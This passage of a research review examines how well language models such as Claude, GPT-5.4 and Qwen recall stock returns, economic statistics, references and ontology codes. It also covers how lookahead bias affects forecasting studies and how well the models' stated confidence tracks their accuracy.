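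Later work tries to measure and remove the effect of memory on forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks the model directly for past outcomes, checks whether its answers contain real information about them, and then tests whether that memory affects its forecasts from news headlines. *Recall Residualisation* proposes removing the part of a model's forecasts that its recalled values can predict, and crediting the model only for the rest. Both methods depend on direct questions, so a figure that a model has stored but doesn't give when asked can still be mistaken for forecasting skill.

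## Monthly stock-market returns

The best recent models can often recall the US stock market's return in a given month to within a quarter of a percentage point. In May 2026, Kotawala reported that Claude Opus 4.7 came that close for 60% of months and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for 12%. On five related series from the same public database, no model came that close more than 15% of the time.

### The market series and its siblings

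Kenneth French, an economist at Dartmouth College, publishes the returns in a free online library named after him and Eugene Fama. Researchers use the returns to judge whether a fund did better than expected for its mix of stocks.

The market series is the return on US stocks as a whole, with larger companies counting for more, minus the return on one-month Treasury bills. According to the Fama/French Data Library, it was 4.86% in June 2025. Each of the five sibling series is the return on one group of stocks minus the return on another. The library's *Description of Fama/French 5 Factors (2x3)* defines the first four:

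- size: small companies minus big ones
- value: companies with a low share price relative to their accounting value minus those with a high one
- profitability: companies with robust profits minus those with weak profits
- investment: companies that invest conservatively minus those that invest aggressively
- momentum: stocks that have recently done well minus those that have done badly

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so Kotawala's tolerance of 0.25 percentage points is 25 basis points. For June 2025, any answer from 4.61% to 5.11% would count as correct.

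In the main prompt, Kotawala named a series and a month and asked for only a signed percentage. For the main results, Kotawala drew three random sets of 40 months from the period July 1963 to December 2022.

### How often the figure is right when the sign is right

The last column of the table divides the share of answers within 25 basis points by the share of correct signs.

| | Correct signs | Within 25 basis points | Correlation | Figure right, if the sign is right |
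|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 60.0% | 0.99 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 35.0% | 0.97 | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 0.94 | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 11.7% | 0.57 | 16% |

As before, results near zero make these estimates upper limits. Only about 4% of months have returns within 0.25 points of zero, so the estimates are at most a few points too high.

For every model, knowing that the sign is correct hardly changes the chance that the figure is correct. That chance rises from 60% to 62% for Opus and from 12% to 16% for Haiku. Sonnet got 94% of signs right, but almost two-thirds of its figures were outside the tolerance.

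All four models did better than guessing. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, someone who always answers 0.5% will be within tolerance for about 4% of months and get 54% of the signs right. Haiku was within tolerance for 12% of months, which is low but too high to be luck.

GPT-5.4 had more figures within tolerance than Sonnet, but it got fewer signs right and had a lower correlation. It seems to have been either very close or quite far off, while Sonnet missed more often but by less. Opus's misses were mostly small, and in an earlier set of 40 months its average error was 0.29 points.

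Forty months are too few to compare models reliably. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.70 in that earlier set and between 0.90 and 0.96 in the three later ones. Haiku's ranged from 0.24 to 0.74.

### Poor recall of the sibling series

Kotawala found a large difference between how well the models did on the market and on the sibling series. A model that was only good at producing plausible returns should do about as well on both. The table shows the correlations over three sets of months for the two sibling series that all four models answered.

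| | Market | Size | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | −0.02 | −0.13 |

Opus knew something about the size series. In the earlier set of 40 months, it got the sign right for 31, but its figure was within tolerance for only five. Some of the figures within tolerance may have been luck, because the related series generally vary less than the market and are easier to guess by chance. The value series has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so always guessing its average would land within tolerance for roughly 6% of months. Opus was within tolerance for four of 40 months, or 10%.

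The library publishes two versions of the size series, one from a set of three series and one from a set of five, so it is not always clear which figure a model should recall. For June 2025, the first version was 0.83% and the second was −0.02%. A model that recalled one of these exactly would have the wrong sign if checked against the other.

The published figures also change, because the library rebuilds the whole history every month. *Noisy Factors* (Akey, Robertson and Simutin, 2024) compared copies of the data that French released in 2005 and 2022. The monthly figures differed by an average of 10 basis points for the market and 22 for the size series. A model that had memorized an old copy perfectly would therefore fall outside a strict tolerance fairly often when checked against a newer one.

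But revisions can't explain the low correlations. For the value series, the differences between the two copies had a standard deviation of 0.67 points, compared with 3.57 for the series itself. That implies a correlation of about 0.98 between the copies, whereas Sonnet's correlation for this series was 0.48.

A more likely reason is that people write about the whole stock market much more often than about these specialist series. The models did even better on the S&P 500, the index news reports usually quote. Opus was within 25 basis points for all 40 months, Sonnet for 85% and GPT-5.4 for 63%. The S&P 500 and the market series have a correlation of 0.99, so a model may partly base its answers about the market series on its memory of the S&P 500. Those answers would often be close but not exact, because the two cover different companies and only the market series subtracts the Treasury bill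 return.

Individual companies' share prices seem to be harder to recall. *MacroLens* (2026) asked models for the closing prices of particular stocks on 200 recent dates. Gemini 3 Flash gave a price 55.5% of the time but was within 5% of the true price only 8.5% of the time. GPT-5.1 declined every question. The dates ran up to June 2025, so some prices may have been too recent to be in the models' training data.

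### Made-up series

Kotawala asked models about 12 months in each of five invented series. The three Anthropic models refused to answer all 180 questions, while five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta gave a number for 295 out of 300.

Whether a model answered had little to do with how accurate its recall was. GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the test, gave a number for every made-up question, but its answers about the real market series had a correlation of −0.32 with the true values. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused every question about the Fama–French series but answered all 40 about the S&P 500, and only one of those answers was within tolerance.

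Opus refused every made-up question but still gave many wrong figures for a real series, monthly momentum returns. It gave a return for 39 of 40 months, but only one was within tolerance and only 16 had the correct sign. A user who had seen those refusals might reasonably, but wrongly, assume the momentum figures were real.

GPT-5.4's probabilities were more spread out for made-up series than for real ones, although its written answers look equally definite for both. OpenAI lets users see the probability GPT-5.4 assigned to each possible next piece of text. Kotawala used these probabilities to calculate the entropy of the first two pieces of each answer, usually the sign and the start of the number. Entropy is 0 bits when the model puts all the probability on one option and 1 bit when it splits it equally between two. Entropy averaged 0.21 bits for the market series, 0.78 for the profitability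 series and 1.14 for the made-up ones. Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities, so Kotawala couldn't run the same check on Claude.

### Months near the training cutoff

Kotawala also asked Opus and Sonnet about the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026. Opus gave a figure for eight of them and Sonnet for three, though both had answered nearly every question about earlier months. Four of Opus's eight figures and one of Sonnet's three were within tolerance.

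Kotawala assumed that the models were unlikely to have seen these returns in training. But Anthropic gives January 2026 as the training data cutoff for both models, so most of the 14 months fall before it. The test therefore provides little evidence about what the models do when they can't have seen the answer. It does suggest that they abstain more often for recent months, about which they have probably read less. Sonnet began abstaining especially early, refusing questions about April 2025 and later months and sometimes explaining that its knowledge ended in July 2025.

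The answers the models did give had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the true returns, which Kotawala takes as a sign that they recalled these months as well as older ones. This is weak evidence for Sonnet, because with only three months, random answers would have a correlation above 0.98 about 6% of the time.

### Recalling two returns but not knowing which is higher

Models usually get directions right more often than figures, but Sonnet did the opposite with monthly market returns. Kotawala gave it 60 pairs of months and asked which month in each pair had the higher return, allowing only the month as an answer. Sonnet chose a month for 40 pairs and was right for 52.5% of those, compared with 50% expected by chance. A stricter prompt made it choose for all 60 pairs, and it was right for 55%.

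Sonnet would have done far better by comparing its own recalled figures, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the true returns in the same set of tests. If returns follow a bell curve, the share of pairs in the right order would be

1 − arccos(0.98) / π ≈ 0.94

A related paper, *Distributional Readout*, found the same gap in eleven models from five companies. When the prompt included both returns, the models picked the higher one more than 90% of the time. So they can compare two numbers they are given, but they do badly when they have to recall both and compare them without writing anything down.

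This probably reflects how models learned the figures. Many documents give the market's return for a particular month, but few compare two arbitrary months. A model can therefore learn to complete "the return in March 2020 was" without learning how March 2020 compares with October 2008. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found a similar pattern for other kinds of facts. When comparing two things, models often chose the wrong one even when the numbers they gave for each implied the right answer.

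Anyone comparing two months should therefore ask for each return separately and then compare the answers. But asking the model to reason its way to a single return is a bad idea. When Kotawala told Sonnet to think step by step, the share of its answers within 25 basis points fell from 34% to 15%. For months it answered both ways, the error was larger with reasoning in 54 of 73 cases. This supports the suspicion that the step-by-step instruction contributed to the errors Crane and colleagues found in answers about GDP growth.

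### Does a sentiment score come from memory?

Some researchers use language models to score how optimistic investors were, then test whether the scores predict returns. To see whether memory could affect such scores, Kotawala gave Sonnet only the month and asked it to rate investor sentiment from −1 to 1. The scores correlated at 0.74 with the market's actual returns. After Kotawala removed the part of the scores predictable from the returns Sonnet recalled, the correlation fell to 0.02.

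*Recall Residualisation* applied this method to 20 combinations of model and dataset. Correlations of up to 0.93 fell to 0.17 or less. Both papers treat the fall as a measure of how much of the apparent skill comes from memory.

But the correlation would have collapsed even if the scores had come from somewhere else. Sonnet's recalled returns are so close to the true ones that removing one nearly removes the other. Suppose that a researcher had scored sentiment from old newspapers, and that these scores also had a correlation of 0.74 with the true returns. If they were related to Sonnet's recalled returns only through the true ones, their correlation with the recalled returns would be 0.74 × 0.98 ≈ 0.725. After the same adjustment, the correlation with the true returns would be

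(0.74 − 0.725 × 0.98) / √(1 − 0.725²) ≈ 0.04

That is almost the same result, although the newspaper scores owe nothing to the model's memory.

Older months give a better test because the models recall them poorly. For 30 months between 1926 and 1965, the correlation between recalled and true returns was only 0.50 for Opus and 0.31 for Sonnet. Sonnet's sentiment scores still rose by about 0.06 for each extra point of true return, nearly the same as for later months. Kotawala suggests that the scores also draw on general knowledge of the period, such as the Great Depression. Using that knowledge isn't recall of a monthly figure, but it is still hindsight, so a researcher couldn't use the scores to test forecasts.

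### Training a small model on an invented series

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows how often a given return appeared in the training text of Claude or GPT-5.4, so Kotawala trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the small open model from the earlier sections, on an invented series of 480 random monthly values. The values had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, much like real market returns.

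In different versions of the training text, each value appeared 0, 1, 5 or 20 times. Kotawala added filler to keep the total length the same. Training went through the text eight times, so a value that appeared five times in the text came up 40 times in total.

Kotawala tested memory in two ways. In the first test, the model had to write the value for a month, as in the tests of Claude and GPT-5.4. In the second, Kotawala calculated the probability the model assigned to each of five candidates: the true value, the same number with the opposite sign, the true value for an adjacent month, a value from another invented series, and a random number. The table shows the second test's results for 30 months. Guessing would rank the true value first 20% of the time and third on average.

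| Times each value appeared in the text | Times the model read it | True value ranked first | Average rank of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 3.33 |
| 1 | 8 | 13% | 3.33 |
| 5 | 40 | 67% | 1.48 |
| 20 | 160 | 93% | 1.07 |

The model showed no detectable memory of values that appeared only once, even though it processed that appearance eight times. When the values appeared 20 times, it reproduced all 30 correctly to two decimal places.

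The two tests disagreed most at five appearances. Kotawala ran this condition four times with different random settings, and the written answers had an average correlation of 0.04 with the true values. The best of the four was the run described earlier, in which 29 true values ranked first but the model wrote only five.

One reason is that choosing among five numbers is easier than producing one out of thousands. Another is that a model writes a number piece by piece and can go wrong at the first digit. Suppose that the true value is 4.37, and that the model gives a 30% chance to 2 as the first digit and 25% to 4. If it always writes the likeliest digit, it starts with 2 and can no longer reach 4.37. But suppose it would have been fairly sure of the remaining digits after a 4, with a 60% chance for each, and unsure after a 2, with no digit above 20%. Then

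probability of 4.37 = 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 9%

probability of any number starting with 2 ≤ 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.2%

The true value is the most probable complete number, but the model writes a different one.

The 67% somewhat overstates the model's recall of which value belonged to which month. The three candidates other than the true value and its neighbour were probably mostly absent from the training text. A model that could recognize numbers from that text but not match them to dates could rule out those three and guess between the other two, ranking the true value first about 50% of the time. Two of the four runs did no better than this, ranking the true value first in about 12 and 15 of 30 months. The other two, with 24 and 29, are much stronger evidence of memory for particular months.

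Other researchers have found that models contain information that they don't output. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ranking answers to factual questions by a model's internal activity with ranking them by its outputs. Across three models, the internal method showed an average of 40% more knowledge. In some cases, a model's internal activity clearly favoured the correct answer, but the model almost never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), Yuchi, Du and Eisner gave small open models pairs of numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models' internal activity identified the larger number more than 90% of the time, but their stated answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

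It is unknown how often the largest models store a figure that they don't write. Kotawala's small model learned only one series, from questions in the same format as the test, whereas Claude and GPT-5.4 learned from a vast mixture of documents. A stored figure is of little use to someone who needs it unless they can get the model to write it.

### Unemployment, inflation and temperature

Kotawala also tested three public statistics from outside the stock market, using 30 months of each. The months came from 1980 to 2024 for unemployment and inflation, and from 1980 to 2023 for the average temperature of the contiguous United States.

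| Share of answers within tolerance | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, within 0.25 points | 100% | 100% |
| Inflation over 12 months, within 0.25 points | 100% | 93% |
| Temperature, within 0.5 degrees Fahrenheit | 30% | 36% |

The perfect scores for unemployment are weaker evidence of recall than a perfect score for inflation, because the tolerance is loose for a rate that changes so slowly. Inflation changes more, so Opus's perfect score there is good evidence that it remembers the figures.

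Kotawala describes the recall of temperature as comparable because the correlations are high, but the errors suggest otherwise. Opus gave four answers on the wrong scale, as departures from the long-run average, which Kotawala found consistent with the official records. These departures averaged about 1.7 degrees in size, which is a rough estimate of how far off someone would have been in those months if they knew only the normal temperature for each time of year. The average error was 1.6 degrees for Sonnet, 1.1 for Opus (without the four answers) and 1.8 for GPT-5.4, so the models may have known little more than the normal temperature for the season.

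## How model size and frequency in the training text affect recall

Larger models recall more facts than smaller ones, and models of any size tend to recall a fact better the more often it appears in their training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combines the two effects in a formula that predicts how accurately a model can list scholarly references on a topic. The formula probably overstates how well models recall numerical results, because other documents repeat a paper's title far more often than its effect size.

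### Checking 8,913 references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models (counting some twice, with and without reasoning) for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with about 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references.

The service SourceVerify looked for each reference and compared it with the real record, field by field. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal or publisher 0.15 each. A field scores 1 if it matches, 0.75 if it is an abbreviation, 0.5 if it matches partially, 0 if the service can't confirm it, and −1 if it contradicts the record. The authenticity score is the weighted average over the fields that the model filled in, with negative totals counted as zero.

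Suppose a model gives the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and no DOI. Then

authenticity = (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.60

A language model then rated the reference as relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). Quality is authenticity multiplied by relevance, so this reference would score 0.60 if relevant and 0.30 if partly relevant. A reference can score highly even if some of its numbers are wrong.

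Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers checked its accuracy. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings. Its only errors were failures to confirm real papers, so it never accepted a fabricated one.

### The formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

- P is the model's number of parameters, in billions.
- S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how much the training text covers the topic.
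- α (1.48) and β (0.46) set how much model size and topic coverage matter.
- γ (−5.19) is a constant that shifts the whole curve.
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its graph is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. It accounts for 60% of the variance in quality across combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic coverage adds 18%. Much of the remaining variance probably comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, although they are the same size.

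For a model with 100 billion parameters and a topic with 100,000 papers, the formula gives a value near the middle of the curve:

σ(1.48 × 2 + 0.46 × 5 − 5.19) = σ(0.07) ≈ 0.52

The predicted quality rises to σ(1.55) ≈ 0.82 with ten times as many parameters, but only to σ(0.53) ≈ 0.63 with ten times as many papers instead.

Straight lines fitted to the results give smaller increases, because they average the steep middle of the curve with its flatter parts. In these fits, tenfold more parameters adds 0.22 to 0.24 within three of the four model families, and tenfold more papers adds about 0.08. Li found a broadly similar effect of size using factual questions instead of references, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding about 16 percentage points to accuracy across 93 open models.

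Increasing model size improves recall least on the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are large extrapolations from a formula fitted to models with at most 0.4 trillion parameters.

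Larger models also recall papers with fewer citations within these topics. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

These are correlations, and Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training text. Other researchers have examined training text directly. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found both a correlation and a causal link between accuracy on a question and the number of relevant training documents. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts appeared in a model's training text and found that the model was more likely to recall the more frequent ones. Kotawala's experiment with invented monthly values, which varied the number of repetitions directly, also suggests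 that repetition improves recall.

### Why rare facts might get lost

Smith and colleagues suggest that models lose rare facts because they store many facts in the same internal dimensions. In this account, each fact corresponds to a direction in a space with N dimensions. At most N directions can all be at right angles to one another, so if a model stores more facts than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap. When the model retrieves one fact, it also retrieves a little of the facts that overlap with it, which is called interference.

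For random directions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N. The model recalls a fact if

signal strength of the fact > 1/√N

Repeating a fact in the training text strengthens its signal, and a larger model has more dimensions, which reduces the interference. For example, a rare fact might have a signal strength of 0.005. With 10,000 dimensions the interference is about 0.01, which is too high for the model to recall the fact, but with a million dimensions it is about 0.001, and the model can recall it. Both models could recall a common fact with a signal strength of 0.05.

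Only part of this account rests on measurements. Earlier research on open models found that overlaps shrink as models get wider, roughly as the account predicts. Smith and colleagues also measured how unevenly the scholarly literature covers different concepts. But they assume how signal strength grows with repetition, how the number of usable dimensions grows with parameters, and how repetition of a single fact grows with the number of papers on its topic. They can observe only the combined effect of these assumptions in their data. They also assume an S-shaped curve, partly because it keeps quality between 0 and 1. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for interference in particular.

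Another possibility is that large models store most rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They then asked the model about the fact without the passage.

Gemini 3 Pro's difficulty with rare facts was mostly in retrieving them. It had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63% from the least-visited pages and 85% from the most-visited.

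These results don't rule out interference, since the passage might strengthen a weak signal enough for the model to detect it. Reasoning before answering also helped the best reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. By contrast, reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less accurate at recalling monthly stock returns. Perhaps related facts can help a model recall where a band first played, but not an arbitrary return.

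Wikipedia facts are also much better known than most research results, so a model that has stored 95% of those facts may have stored very few effect sizes from ordinary papers.

### From references to figures

Smith and colleagues say that their formula is untested on numerical quantities. There are two reasons to expect models to do worse on them. First, the models in their study chose which papers to list, so they could list the ones they recalled best, whereas a recall-only test specifies the study. Second, the number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how often a particular figure is repeated. Thousands of papers on malaria prevention may mention bed nets without reporting the effect size from a particular trial.

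The Human Phenotype Ontology is a standard list of signs and symptoms, each with a seven-digit code. Ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models for the codes of all 18,988 terms, and of 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of cells. They also counted how often the terms and codes appear in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers.

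| | Signs and symptoms | Parts of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average mentions of a term | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average mentions of its code | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Correct codes, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Correct codes, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |

The terms for signs and symptoms are about eight times as common as those on the other list, but the models were only about half as accurate on their codes. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the code rather than the frequency of the term. The two lists differ in other ways, but the same pattern appeared within each one. The models gave the correct code for only 0.3% of the signs and symptoms that nobody had used to describe a disease in the standard database.

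Frequency matters less when a model can work out the answer. *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave the correct gene symbol for 95% of protein names, however common the symbol was. Many gene symbols abbreviate the protein's name, as TP53 does for tumour protein p53. An effect size is more like an arbitrary code, although knowledge of the field can narrow the range of plausible values.

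Numbers are also among the last parts of a reference that models learn. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 list 100 computer-science papers and checked them by hand. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 partly correct and 17 fabricated. Among the partly correct ones, the title and first author were more often right for papers with more citations. Accuracy rose much less for volume and page numbers, which were still unreliable for very highly cited papers.

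Niimi found no relationship between a paper's citation count and whether the model got its year right, and suggests that models guess the year from when a topic was popular. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because Niimi asked for "recent" papers and used 2023 as the example year. All four faulty references that Niimi prints in detail are wrongly dated 2023.

People who cite a paper in full usually give its volume and page numbers but rarely its effect size. A model may therefore need far more citations of a paper to learn its effect size than to learn its page numbers. This could explain why Claude Opus 4.7 got no effect sizes right, even for the social-science papers it said it knew.

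Language models also recall official statistics less well than other facts about the same places. In *LocalBench* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 33% of non-numerical questions about US counties but only 6% of numerical ones, partly because it declined to answer most of the numerical questions. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries. The model correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics such as fertility and mortality.

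Afolabi and colleagues also asked eight models the same 100 questions, mostly about population and health, for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In English, the three strongest models got 66% to 79% right for Britain and the United States, but no more than 29% for Nigeria. The comparison is imperfect because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single report on a 2024 survey, which may have barely appeared in the models' training text. Afolabi and colleagues counter that the models did no better on the 2006 census, but only three questions concern it.

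The models' average scores for the United States and Britain were within about one point of each other, even though there is more text about the United States, which suggests that recall doesn't depend only on the amount of text about a country. Afolabi and colleagues think that Nigerian statistics are hard to recall because they are mostly in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. If so, the amount of text about a country is a poor guide to how often a model has read a particular number. They didn't count how often each figure appears online, so this explanation is a guess.

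### When sources disagree

The literature often has more than one figure for the same thing, and models often recall only one of them. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built ElephantBench, a test of 1,094 questions to which reliable sources give different answers. They told models to state every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave all the answers for 52% of questions, gave only some of them for 45%, and failed on 2%.

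Models recall some disagreements between sources much more easily than others. Thirty of the 32 models gave both common estimates of deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic, 50 million and 100 million, but none gave both reported counts of the votes in favour of New Zealand's same-sex marriage bill at its first reading, 78 and 80. Many accounts of the pandemic discuss the range of estimates, so a model can learn the two numbers together, while few people discuss the difference between the vote counts.

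Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a large web collection supported each account. Models were more likely to give both accounts when more documents supported the less common one. When more documents supported the more common one, models were more likely to give at least one account, but usually gave only one. As with Smith and colleagues' topics, these counts are a proxy for the models' training text.

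A model may leave out an account it remembers. For example, the vote count was later corrected, so a model might reasonably give only one number. The 52% therefore probably understates how often the best model had stored both accounts.

ElephantBench found little sign of the blending that may affect recalled GDP growth. A blended answer, such as 79 votes, would normally count as a failure, and failures were rare among the best models. When these models erred, they usually gave one of the two real figures without mentioning the other.

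When asked for a research result, a model is likely to give the figure that people repeat most, which isn't necessarily the most accurate. In Aczel and colleagues' studies, for example, the original effect sizes tended to be larger than those from the reanalyses. If later articles keep quoting the original number, a model could recall it perfectly and still overstate the effect.

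## Whether stated confidence picks out the right figures

A model's stated confidence is usually a poor guide to which of its figures are right. Models are often almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, and ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time often contain it less than half the time. In some recent tests, however, models were more often right when they were more confident, and they abstained more on questions they had got wrong.

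Holtdirk and colleagues did not report their model's confidence ratings, so the best evidence comes from related tasks, such as predicting new experiments, making rough estimates and answering factual questions.

### Calibration, coverage and ranking

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. For intervals, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share that contain the true value. Of 100 intervals stated at 95% confidence, about 95 should do so, and chance alone would rarely bring the count below 91.

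A model can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 figures right and states 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to pick out the 60 correct figures because they are all the same. Another model states 99% confidence for its 60 right answers and 95% for its 40 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but anyone who discovers the pattern can remove all the wrong figures by discarding answers rated below 97%.

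Someone deciding which recalled figures to use therefore needs a model that states higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Poor calibration is easier to fix, because a user who knows that answers given 99% confidence are right 60% of the time can adjust for it. But no adjustment can separate right answers from wrong ones when the model states the same confidence in both.

Researchers use "calibration" for both properties. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) call these the frequency and discriminatory senses of the word, and use it only in the discriminatory sense, which is about ranking.

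In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 older models 655 medical exam questions, each in three wordings. The models chose from four options and divided 100 percentage points of confidence among the four. Their confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

Google's Gemini got 59% of the questions right with an average confidence of 86.5%. Subtracting 27 points from every rating would correct the average, but its average confidence in right and wrong answers would still differ by less than two points. The largest gaps were 5.9 points for Llama 3 70B and 5.4 points for GPT-4o, whose confidence averaged 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. If the standard deviations that Omar and colleagues report are for individual questions, GPT-4o would have rated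 a right answer higher than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Predicting experiments the models haven't read

In *SciPredict*, the prediction test with 405 tasks from recent experiments, the models' confidence was almost useless for identifying correct predictions. The researchers gave 15 models the set-up of each experiment and the measurements taken, with web search turned off. The models predicted the outcome, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and rated how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. They got 14% to 26% of the outcomes right, and their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever ratings they gave.

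Human experts also averaged about 20%, but their ratings were informative. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they judged impossible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they judged very feasible. The second group must have been fairly small. Even if the experts got only 5% of all other questions right, at most about a fifth of the questions could have been in it:

0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 5% = 20%

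The experts may also have had the advantage of being free to look things up. In one published example, an expert who correctly predicts a measurement from a particle collider cites particular figures in earlier papers.

Some of the models' correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which no rating could have picked out. But luck can't fully explain the result, because the models did better on questions that experts rated as more feasible. Some outcomes were easier to predict, and the models' own ratings did not reflect this.

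The questions were 40% multiple-choice, 32% free-form and 28% numerical. A numerical answer counted as correct if it fell within a range set by experts. The table shows the results without background information beyond the experiment itself.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, correct | 36.2% | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| Free form, fully correct | 22.4% | 17.8% | 22.1% |
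| Numerical, correct | 12.8% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Average confidence, multiple choice | 4.42 | 3.78 | 3.33 |
| Average confidence, numerical | 4.19 | 2.18 | 2.29 |

The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so guessing would get 25% to 33% right. The experts did about that well, and Claude Opus 4.5 did only slightly better.

Claude and the experts were much less confident about numerical questions than about multiple-choice ones. Gemini's confidence hardly changed, although it got only about one in eight numerical answers right. Claude's ratings therefore gave some information about which kind of question was hard. But low confidence in numerical answers as a group doesn't show which 14% of them are correct, and the main comparison of confidence with accuracy combines all three question formats.

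These results bear only indirectly on recall. A model that has never read a result can base its confidence only on how predictable the result seems. A model that has read it might also be able to detect that it remembers the number. GPT-5.4's probabilities, for example, were more concentrated for real stock-market series than for made-up ones. A model could therefore be poor at judging which experiments are predictable but better at judging which figures it remembers. A model that guesses a figure it doesn't remember, though, is in much the same position as the models in *SciPredict*.

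### Choosing the real abstract

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, found a much closer link between confidence and accuracy. Their test, BrainBench, has 200 pairs of abstracts, each with one from a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Neuroscience* and a copy with different results. On average, the models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time, and neuroscientists 63.4%.

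The models did not state an answer or a confidence rating. Luo and colleagues instead calculated the perplexity of each abstract, which measures how surprising the text is to the model. If an abstract has t pieces of text, x₁ to xₜ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the text before xᵢ))

A model that gave every piece of a text a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the size of the difference as its confidence. In every model, accuracy was higher when the difference was larger. Luo and colleagues call this good calibration, but they used only the order of the differences, so the result shows only that confidence ranked the choices by how likely they were to be right.

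Ranking may have worked better here because the confidence came directly from the model's probabilities. Luo and colleagues warn that asking models for judgements in words may be less reliable. But most chatbot users can't measure perplexity, and some developers don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate it.

The task is also weak evidence about recall of figures. The test's designers made the false abstracts by, for example, changing "increases" to "decreases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. Suppose the real abstract reports that blocking a receptor impaired memory by 23%, and the altered one that it improved memory by 23%. A model can choose correctly by predicting that the receptor supports memory, without recalling the figure, which is the same in both. A test of figures would keep the direction the same and offer different numbers, such as 23% and 31%.

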